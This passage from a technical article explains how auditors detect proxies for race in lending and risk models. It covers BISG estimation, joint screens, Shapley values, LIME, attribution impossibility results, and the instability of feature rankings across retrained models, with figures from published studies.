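Real inputs overlap more than those in the example. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) tested the textbook claim that enough weak inputs reveal race almost perfectly, using the records of 5.2 million US patients, with 1,232 inputs. Names and addresses alone gave an average AUC of 0.893 across racial groups. Adding everything else, including about a thousand diagnosis codes, raised it only to 0.907. Without names and addresses, the other inputs never did as well.

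These results are evidence against near-perfect reconstruction, at least in health records. They don't imply that alarms will be rare, because the threshold is so close to chance. Cheng and colleagues also cite research on Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

An alarm means that some model could use the inputs to produce a large group gap, but the inputs may still be legitimate. Sharma points out that if creditworthiness differs between groups, inputs that predict it well will probably reveal the group when combined. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a similar problem in California, where prosecutors read police reports with racial information redacted. The alleged crime may be correlated with race, and a victim's words may contain racial cues that a prosecutor still needs to read, so the redaction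 has to balance hiding race against keeping the information prosecutors need.

The joint screen is therefore more useful for comparisons than as a pass/fail test. A lender considering adding 900 alternative variables to 100 conventional ones could run the screen with and without them, much as Cheng and colleagues added their inputs in stages. A large rise in AUC would show that the new variables add information about race, but not which ones do, because dropping any one input from a diffuse proxy barely changes the result.

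### Race estimated from surnames and addresses

Both kinds of screen require data on who belongs to which group, and lenders often don't have it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains that auto lenders and other non-mortgage lenders in the US generally may not collect applicants' race. Many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname. About 71% of Americans called Smith, for example, are white and 23% are Black. BISG then multiplies each probability by the share of that group's members who live in the applicant's neighbourhood, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

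Errors in these estimates usually make proxies look weaker. Sharma gives the example of two equal groups and a method that assigns members a probability of 0.9 and non-members 0.1. In a region where 95% of people are members, the average estimate is

$$0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86$$

The region should reach the threshold of 0.95 but appears to miss it. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to 0.86 to compensate. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the input being tested. To measure the errors, the reviewer needs some people whose race is known.

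ZIP code violates that condition because BISG uses location to estimate race. A joint screen has the same problem when many inputs depend on where people live. Its predictor can learn to reproduce the address part of the estimate, which makes it seem better at predicting race than it is. Estimating race from surnames alone, as *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) does to measure approval gaps, avoids this problem but discards the information in location.

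Accuracy also varies by group. In Cheng and colleagues' data, a version of BISG that also used first names had an average AUC of 0.86 across five groups, but only 0.69 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Screening for proxies for that group would therefore rely on particularly poor labels.

### False alarms among hundreds of tests

If a lender tests 1,000 inputs unrelated to race at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look related to it by chance. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests removes nearly all of these false positives, but it also makes weak proxies harder to detect. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 inputs is "yes" for 52% of one group and 48% of the other. In a sample of 10,000 people, each correlation would be about four times its standard error, and the corrected cut-off is slightly above four. The test would therefore miss about half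 of the inputs, although all 1,000 together identify the group about 90% of the time. With a million people, the test would flag all of them, along with every other input with a real but trivial association.

Sharma's test has another weakness. The highest share among many regions may come from a small region with an unusual sample. The census analysis therefore used a lower confidence bound for each share and left out values with fewer than 30 people. That excluded Laos, even though all 23 people born there were Asian or Pacific Islander.

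Testing combinations of inputs produces far more false alarms. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, which would produce about 25,000 false alarms at the 5% level. The joint screen avoids this by giving one result for each protected attribute, provided the auditor measures it on held-out people, because a flexible model with 1,000 inputs can appear to predict almost anything on its own training data.

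### Different models, same result

Neither kind of screen uses the lender's model. The two earlier scores are built on the same 200 inputs, so they get the same screening results. The single-input tests flag neither score, and the joint screen gives an AUC of 0.98 for both. But the score that adds a point for every yes has a 20-point gap between groups, while the one that subtracts points for half the inputs has no gap. To tell them apart, an auditor has to examine how each score uses its inputs.

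## Reading feature attributions for a single model

A feature attribution method divides a model's output, or its overall behaviour, into amounts credited to each input. Unlike a screen, it uses the lender's model, so it may distinguish between two scores built on the same inputs. Auditors can choose from several methods, which can give completely different results for the same model because each measures something different.

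### How Shapley values share out a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. For a model, they assign each input a share of the difference between one person's score and the average score.

Suppose the average applicant scores 500 and one applicant scores 550. We would expect her to score 510 if we knew only that she had a steady job, and 520 if we knew only that she had savings. Together the two facts add 50 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, because the model gives a bonus for having both. The credit for each fact depends on which we learn first. If we start with the job, it adds 10 points and the savings then add 40. If we start with the savings, they add 20 and the job then adds 30. The Shapley value of each fact is its average credit over both orders, which is 20 points for the job and 30 for the savings.

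With $n$ inputs, the credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ runs over every subset of the other inputs, and $v(S)$ is the score we would expect if we knew only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

For 200 inputs the sum has almost $10^{60}$ terms, so software has to estimate it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a family of estimates called SHAP. One version, Kernel SHAP, picks a sample of sets. For each set, it runs the model with those inputs at the applicant's values and the rest filled in from other people's records. It then fits a weighted linear regression to the results, and with the right weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. For a linear model with independent inputs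 there is a shortcut:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the input's weight, $x_i$ the person's value and $\bar{x}_i$ the average value. SHAP explains one person's score at a time. To rank inputs for a whole model, analysts usually average the absolute values across people.

### LIME, shuffling and leaving an input out

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates how a model behaves for records similar to one person's. LIME makes many altered copies of the person's record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they show how the original model responds to changes in the inputs for people like this one.

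LIME can quickly expose a strong signal. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. But Ribeiro and colleagues limit each explanation to a small number of inputs. They write that when hundreds of inputs contribute to a prediction, it is "not reasonable to expect any user to comprehend" it, even if every weight is available.

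Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when the auditor shuffles one input's values among people. The model stays the same, so the test shows how much that model relies on the input. Leaving one input out means training a new model without it and comparing the two models. The comparison shows whether the input provides anything the other inputs can't replace.

In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) distinguish both of these from whether changing a fact about someone would change their real outcome. A lender's model might raise people's scores when they close a credit card, even if closing it has no effect on whether they repay. They also criticise methods that change some inputs while holding others fixed, because this can create impossible combinations, such as a person who graduated before being born.

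### An unused copy of an input

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that distinguishes the inputs a model uses from those that merely predict its output. The model's output is $x_1$. A second input, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$, but the model ignores it. Both inputs are 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half, so the average output is 0.5. For someone whose inputs are both 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and a feature attribution divides that difference between the two inputs.

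The answer depends on how $v(S)$ handles the unknown inputs. Interventional Shapley values fill them in from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. Knowing that $x_2$ is 1 then leaves the expected output at 0.5, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 0 and $x_1$ gets the full 0.5.

Conditional Shapley values, sometimes called observational, fill in the unknown inputs from people who share the known values. Learning $x_2 = 1$ first reveals that $x_1$ is also 1, which raises the expected output by 0.5. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_2$ a value of 0.25, which is half the credit, even though it is a copy that the model doesn't use.

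If $x_2$ were race and $x_1$ a perfect proxy for it, interventional values would give race nothing and conditional values would give it half. The other methods also differ on this example:

| Method | What it measures | Credit when the model uses only $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | How the output changes when someone sets the input | All to $x_1$ |
| Conditional Shapley values | How the expected output changes when someone learns the input | Half to each |
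| LIME | How the output responds to changes near one person | All to $x_1$ |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy the model loses when someone shuffles the input | All to $x_1$ |
| Leaving one input out | Accuracy a new model loses without the input | None to either, because each can replace the other |

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but approximated them by assuming that inputs are independent, which produces interventional values. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with interventional values, because a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships in the outside world. To measure one input's effect, an investigator should therefore set that input without changing the others. Conditioning on an input changes what we expect the other inputs to be, so it mixes their effects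 with its own.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show how this could mislead a fairness audit. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten inputs: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional values still gave credit to the other seven, including sex, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to sex.

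Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of value and reset up to ten of the top inputs to their averages, one after another. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional one. The conditional values spread credit to correlated inputs, and changing those inputs barely changed the model's output.

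Conditional values did better in a biological test, where the aim was to learn about genes rather than about the model. The researchers used 40 of 1,000 genes to simulate patients' responses to a drug, then trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. A ranking by conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes.

Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional values to look for bias. They trained a model on 25,535 people's health records to predict death within five years, without giving it body mass index. Body mass index still had nonzero conditional values, because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. The same calculation could reveal that a model's output tracks a protected attribute it never received. They concede that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, could find this too.

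Both versions have practical drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that interventional values require running the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs, while conditional values require a model of how all the inputs are related. Such a model is hard to build with hundreds of inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the shortcut of averaging over people in the data who match on the known inputs can fail badly. If every value in someone's record is unique, all inputs get equal credit, whatever the model does. Exact incomes and account balances could easily cause this.

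Experts still disagree about which values to use by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts the position of Janzing and colleagues with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional values can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated inputs. Many auditors will get interventional values by default. According to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), TreeSHAP, a popular method for models built from decision trees, computes interventional values. These values give race zero credit in every blind model, so a zero for race is not evidence that the model lacks proxies.

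### Crediting race in a model that never received it

Cohort Shapley, a close relative of conditional values, needs only people's characteristics and the model's predictions. It assigns a value to a set of facts about someone by averaging the predictions for everyone who matches on those facts. Because it never runs the model, it doesn't create impossible combinations of characteristics, and it can include race even if race wasn't an input to the model. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) found that only one other method in its comparison could measure the importance of race in such a model.

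Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Race was not one of its inputs, and the researchers had no access to the algorithm. They used records of 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and considered race, gender, age, number of prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony. They coded each prediction as 1 for the riskier categories and 0 for the others.

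Race received positive credit for every Black defendant, averaging +0.067, and negative credit for every white defendant, averaging −0.101. When the researchers repeated the calculation with recorded reoffending in place of the predictions, the averages were +0.032 and −0.048. Race was therefore about twice as strongly related to the predictions as to recorded reoffending, after sharing credit with the other four variables. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, because a variable missing from the data could change the size or sign of these effects.

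The method has trouble with hundreds of inputs because it relies on finding people whose inputs match the target person's. In a sample of 10,000 people, if each yes/no input splits the remaining matches roughly in half, hardly anyone is left after 13 inputs. The auditor therefore has to choose a few variables. If race is the only one, its credit is the average score of the person's racial group minus the overall average, which anyone can calculate without Shapley values.

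An auditor should choose the version that fits the claim being tested. Interventional values are better for testing whether a score depends on a particular input. Measuring how closely a score tracks race requires conditional values or cohort Shapley, with race added to the list of variables. Credit for race would not prove that the model uses a proxy in any objectionable sense, any more than a correlation between its scores and race would. Neither version can establish that inputs help *only* because they encode race, since that would require refitting the model and both versions take the trained model as given.

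### SHAP on the 200-input model

In the earlier example, members of group A are 10 points riskier than members of group B, and a blind linear model adds 0.33 points of risk for each yes. Half the population says yes to each question, so the shortcut for linear models gives a yes

$$0.33\times(1-0.5)\approx 0.17 \text{ points}$$

and a no −0.17 points. Averaged in absolute terms, every input is worth 0.17 points, or 0.5% of the total. A chart of the top ten inputs would show 5% of the total, and chance would decide which ten appeared.

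SHAP's calculations are correct here. The 200 small SHAP values add up to 3.3 points above the population average for the average member of A and 3.3 points below it for the average member of B, which accounts for the whole 6.7-point gap. But a ranked list ranks inputs individually, and no single input matters much.

The other methods have the same problem. Shuffling one input raises the model's squared error by only 0.7%, whereas shuffling all 200 together, so that each person receives someone else's full set of answers, multiplies it by five. Retraining the model without one input reduces the group gap from 6.69 points to 6.68. If LIME were limited to showing ten inputs, it would have to select them from 200 equally important ones.

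Averaging absolute values also discards the direction of each effect. The earlier score with a 20-point group gap and the one with no gap have identical importance charts, because every input in both has an average absolute value of 0.5. Their signed values differ, because in the score with no gap a yes to any of the second 100 questions counts against the person.

Conditional values would make the diffuse proxy much easier to see if the auditor added group membership to the list. In the blind model, membership would get about 1 of the 3.3 points for the average member of A, even though the model never receives it. The other 2.3 points would be spread over 200 inputs, so membership would rank first. But the auditor would need to know how all 200 inputs and group membership vary together to calculate this exactly. The result also wouldn't identify the inputs responsible, and comparing the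 two groups' average scores would reveal the gap with far less work.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

The 200-input model is linear, so its SHAP values describe it exactly. Another difficulty with more flexible models is that a SHAP value may not show how a small change in an input would affect the score, even if the model has only one input. Suppose a model scores people on income alone, so that the SHAP value for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. If everyone earning between $25,000 and $35,000 scores 60 and the average is 50, an applicant who earns $30,000 gets a SHAP value of +10, but a small pay rise wouldn't change their score. In another model, the score might climb steeply with income and pass through the average of 50 at $30,000. The same applicant would then get a SHAP value of zero, even though a small pay rise would increase their score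 a lot.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The credits add up to the person's score minus the average score.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's credit depends only on its own function.

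SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. The theorem also assumes that the models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, for their predictions to vary freely outside the neighbourhood of the person of interest, and that some of the comparison data lie outside that neighbourhood. It applies to inputs that can take more than a few values, which excludes yes/no inputs.

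Under these conditions, any SHAP value can occur with any model behaviour near the person. If an auditor wants to know whether raising an input would raise the score, or whether the score responds to the input at all, no rule based only on the SHAP value can guarantee a better answer than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce models like this. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used the attributions to predict how each network would respond to small changes in its inputs, then compared the predictions with the actual responses. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope of the output at one point, did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

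An auditor can avoid the theorem's limits in several ways. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. An auditor can also change the inputs and rerun the model instead of using attributions. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The check would catch over 90% of such cases with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so an exhaustive search over 200 inputs is impractical. An auditor who already suspects a particular set of inputs needs far fewer runs.

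*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that credits for single inputs can't represent some very simple functions that involve just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. This would suit a diffuse proxy better if the auditor could find the right group.

### Planted signals that users didn't know about

Reading attributions is easier when the auditor knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also help an auditor who doesn't know. The researchers trained image models to rely on a planted signal. In one task, a model estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, and the signal was a hospital tag pasted onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred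 background. Adding the signal to a new image switched the model's prediction to the linked category more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for models trained without the signal, which confirmed that the models relied on it.

The team applied four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients but not SHAP or LIME. Each method maps the parts of an image that mattered. The team compared these maps on a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. For X-rays with a tag, the tag-reliant model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Someone who knew to include tagged images could therefore find the model's reliance on the tag.

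The maps were less useful for X-rays without a tag. The similarity between the tag-reliant model's maps and the clean model's maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal. The lower figures count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so those three methods did produce different maps for the two models. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and an auditor rarely has a clean model for comparison.

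False alarms were also common. On tagged X-rays, maps from clean models had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map, although those models did not use the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. Of the three signals, the blur is most like a diffuse proxy because it covers the whole background.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted signal and participants had no warning, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had been warned about possible signals and used a method that tests for concepts the user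 names in advance.

These experiments used only images, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the findings extend to other kinds of data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations and argues that some may work for unknown signals after all.

### Explanations as bias detectors

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications and conclude that explanation methods applied to a finished model are "structurally incapable" of certifying that it uses the same reasoning for different groups. They argue that this is a causal question, which data on inputs and outputs can't settle without causal assumptions. They also cite demonstrations that developers can build discriminatory models that look fair under SHAP and LIME. These are good reasons not to accept a SHAP chart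 with no suspicious attributions as proof of fairness, but weaker reasons to ignore a large attribution to a suspicious input, which the auditor can investigate with other tests.

In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP and LIME as sources of such leads. They trained models to predict high incomes from three sets of US census data: the 1994 extract and 2023 data from California and Louisiana. When sex was an input, both methods generally showed it counting for men and against women. The researchers then retrained the models without sex. The table's credit columns give the difference between men's and women's average credit for sex, among people predicted to have high incomes. The gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women who received that prediction.

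| Data | Gap with sex as an input | SHAP credit for sex | LIME credit for sex | Gap without sex as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1994 | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| California, 2023 | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.064 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 0.256 | 0.194 | 0.216 | 0.129 |

SHAP's credit for sex was a poor indicator of the size of the gap, since it was lowest in the 1994 data, where the gap was larger than in California. But unlike LIME's, it ranked the datasets correctly by how much the gap would fall without sex as an input, from 0.013 in the 1994 data to 0.127 in Louisiana. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and the credits come from samples of only 50 or 100 people per group.

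The way analysts combine the credits also matters. When Papanikou and colleagues averaged the absolute values of LIME's credits for the 1994 data, sex appeared equally important for men and women. The signed averages showed that it mostly counted against women.

After the researchers removed sex from the 1994 model, SHAP gave more credit to marital status and relationship status, which anyone reading the chart could recognise as proxies for sex. A proxy spread across many inputs would be much harder to spot. If the model in the 200-input example received group membership directly, SHAP would give membership 5 points for each member of A and the other inputs nothing. Retraining the model without membership would replace that single entry with 200 entries of 0.17 points each.

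## Checking whether the ranking survives retraining

A feature attribution describes one trained model. Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive, and training often involves randomness, such as which rows each decision tree receives. A retrained model can make almost the same predictions and still have a different input at the top of its SHAP ranking. Anyone who plans to call an input discriminatory therefore needs to know whether it would still rank high after retraining.

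### Why near-equal models rely on different inputs

Suppose a model predicts repayment from an applicant's income and the average income in their neighbourhood. Each input has a standard deviation of 1, and the best linear model gives each a weight of 1. Moving an amount $d$ of weight from one input to the other raises the expected squared error by

$$2d^2(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the inputs. Say the best model has a squared error of 4. With a correlation of 0.9, changing the weights to 1.5 and 0.5 raises the error by only 1.25%. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the same change would raise it by 12.5%.

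When the error barely depends on how the model splits the weight, chance affects the split more. In samples of 1,000 people, the difference between the two fitted weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, three times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. Either input could get the larger weight. A reviewer might accuse the lender of using location as a proxy for race if neighbourhood income did, but the model would look unobjectionable if the applicant's own income did.

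Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) ask in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* whether the most accurate model necessarily gives the most accurate interpretation. There is no reason to expect it to if several models are about equally accurate.

### Simulated mortgages in Boston

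Gillis and Spiess (2019) gave an early demonstration for lending in *Big Data and Discrimination*. They used records of mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990. The records showed whether lenders approved each application but not whether borrowers repaid, so Gillis and Spiess simulated defaults from the approvals and matched the overall default rate to published figures. In their simulation, race had no direct effect on default. They trained models on 2,000 applicants with about 50 variables each and tested them on another 2,000.

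The first model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. When race was an input, predicted default rates differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Much of the difference remained after race was removed. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

This is good evidence that a gap can remain after the most obvious proxies are deleted. It is weaker evidence of proxy use, because variables other than race explained all the differences in default between groups in the simulation. The remaining variables could have predicted default directly, or stood in for the deleted ones, without acting as proxies for race.

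Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted a lasso to each, letting it choose among more than 80 yes/no variables. It chose a few variables consistently, but the rest of the selection changed considerably from sample to sample. The predictions hardly changed. Gillis and Spiess plotted them for the first three samples, and each racial group's distribution looked much the same across all three. They write that which rule the algorithm picks "may come down to a flip of a coin".

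Lasso exaggerates the instability by picking one input from a correlated group, and it can include a variable with a tiny weight. But Gillis and Spiess point out that even a stable rule wouldn't be easy to interpret if it gave many variables a small weight each.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this instability into a theorem about rankings. They define three properties:

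- **Faithful.** If a model's attributions give one input more credit than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete.** The ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

A ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose one model relies more on ZIP code and a retrained version relies more on income. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say ZIP code above income. To be stable, it must keep that order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

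The paper applies this to an audit that compares a suspected proxy with a permitted input. If the two are correlated and matter equally, the proxy ranks higher in about half of all retrained models. If an auditor examines one model and flags the proxy for ranking higher, the result depends on chance, and two auditors with separately trained models will disagree half the time. Flagging every input above some minimum level of credit would be more reliable, since both inputs might exceed that level every time.

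### What is proved and what is assumed

Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the core argument, which assumes only that two models rank a pair in opposite orders. The conclusion is almost true by definition, because one fixed ranking can't match two models that disagree. Its practical importance depends on how often models disagree.

Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement is inevitable when two correlated inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training method treats them alike. Each order then has a probability of one half, provided that exact ties never happen, for which they give only an informal argument. Real inputs are rarely interchangeable. For those, the paper approximates the flip rate, which is the share of retrained models that put a pair in the less common order, as

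$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two inputs' average importance, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% when $\Delta$ is zero, 16% when it equals $\sigma$ and about 2% when it is twice $\sigma$. By this formula, the audit theorem's stated condition is too loose, because it allows $\Delta$ to exceed $\sigma$, while the ranking is close to a coin toss only when $\Delta$ is much smaller than $\sigma$.

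Caraker and colleagues' results for particular kinds of model need stronger assumptions. Boosted trees are built in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors of earlier ones, so whichever correlated input the first tree uses can receive most of the importance. They derive a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the importance of that input and that of the others, which is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations, the trees used the first input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others, depending on tree depth.

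### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, using different random seeds, and compared the SHAP rankings of pairs of inputs with correlations above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%. This happened in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% of those with 20 or more.

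These percentages are shares of datasets, and a dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair. Datasets with more inputs have more pairs, which explains part of the rise to 93%. The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models will miss many borderline pairs. But the paper also calculates that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold by chance, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily be counted as unstable.

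Individual pairs are more informative. The first two pairs in the table come from a dataset of breast tumour measurements, and the others come from simulated credit data.

| Pair of inputs | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

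Two inputs must be similarly important, as well as highly correlated, for their ranking to be unstable. The researchers found no unstable pairs of inputs in data on 32,581 real loans from LendingClub. Age had a correlation of 0.86 with length of credit history, but it was rated about three times as important.

When flips occur, they can change the reason a lender gives for rejecting an applicant. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 retrained models was used.

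### Averaging over 25 models

Their remedy gives up completeness. The auditor trains about 25 models with different seeds, averages each input's SHAP importance across them, and reports a tie when the difference between two inputs is small relative to its variation. In simulated data, averaging reduced the flip rate for correlated pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. Recalculating SHAP on resampled data for a single model made no difference, because the instability came from differences between models and not from errors in estimating SHAP.

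The models also have to be independent. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) found that a single model with as many trees as the whole collection gave the least reproducible rankings of any method it tested. Averaging over independent models raised the stability score, where 1 is best, from 0.34 to 0.93 on the tumour data. On Californian house prices, the score was already 0.97 and rose only to 0.98.

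Twenty-five models are not always enough. To get a flip rate of 5%, the required number is about

$$2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Ranking worst perimeter and worst area reliably requires averaging over about 120 models. With averages of 25, their order still flipped 30% of the time. If two inputs are exactly equal in importance, no number of models is enough, because their averages will always differ slightly, in a random direction. Reporting them as tied keeps the report stable.

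### Auditing the model in use

A regulator could reply that it doesn't matter whether the ranking survives retraining, because only the original model scored the applicants. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. The reply holds when the regulator has the original model and asks whether its scores depended on an input. Lighthouse Reports was in that position with Rotterdam's model file.

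Even then, the auditor should check for noise in the SHAP estimates. The researchers repeated Kernel SHAP on one unchanged neural network, each time filling in unknown inputs from a different random set of records. With 50 records per set, 11% of pairs were unstable, and with 200 records, 4% were. Retraining the network made 87% of pairs unstable, so most of the instability disappears when the model stays the same.

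For a deployed model, averaging could even mislead. If it happens to rely heavily on ZIP code and most of its siblings don't, the average will make ZIP code look less important than it was to the people the model rejected. The auditor should report the deployed model's own attributions and use the siblings to judge whether the finding would recur. (Stability is no guarantee of honesty either, since developers can make explanations misleading on purpose.)

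The reply fails when the conclusion has to apply to other models. A lender that retrains every quarter may have replaced the model before the audit ends. A regulator without access to the original may have to build a substitute, in which the inputs could rank differently. And if the proposed fix is deleting an input and retraining, the next model may rely on a correlated one.

### Two hundred equal inputs

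The inputs in the 200-input example have pairwise correlations of only 0.01, so most of the evidence about correlated pairs doesn't apply to them. Credit can't shift from one input to another, and $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is almost exactly 1. But the core argument and the formula for the flip rate don't depend on correlation. All the inputs are equally important, so $\Delta$ is zero for every pair, and retraining on a fresh sample reverses the order of any given pair half the time.

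Suppose the lender retrains the blind linear model on separate samples of 10,000 people. Each weight varies around 0.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is enough to make the order of the inputs random. Two top-ten lists would share an average of 0.5 inputs. But the gap between the groups would stay within about 0.1 points of 6.7 in nearly every sample. An auditor who compared the lists would see only noise, even though all the models discriminate almost equally.

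The workflow that Caraker and colleagues recommend would miss this because it begins by selecting pairs of inputs with correlations above 0.5. No pairs here meet that threshold, so an auditor following the workflow would conclude that the ranking from a single model is reliable. Testing all 19,900 pairs would work better, though a thousand or more would still look different by chance. The correct ranking is a 200-way tie, which is stable and accurate but gives the auditor no particular input to name.

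### The range of importance across good models

Fisher and colleagues take another approach and ask how much any good model could rely on an input. They measure reliance with permutation importance, expressed as a ratio:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{\text{average error after shuffling}}{\text{average error before shuffling}}$$

A reliance of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the input, and 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the error. The next step is to find the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type whose error is within a set margin of a benchmark model's. If the lowest value is well above 1, all of these models rely on the input. If the range includes 1, at least one of them can do without it.

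Correlated inputs widen the range, because a model can use either one. Fisher and colleagues also define a version that shuffles values only among people who match on the other inputs, which isolates the information unique to one input. Like conditional Shapley values, this version is hard to calculate with many inputs. The range is practical to calculate for linear models and some flexible ones, but calculating it for neural networks was an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote.

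They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, without access to its formula. They examined a broad class of models that could predict COMPAS scores fairly accurately, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class depends on those characteristics as much as COMPAS does. They could also have a substantial effect on the scores without being dominant.

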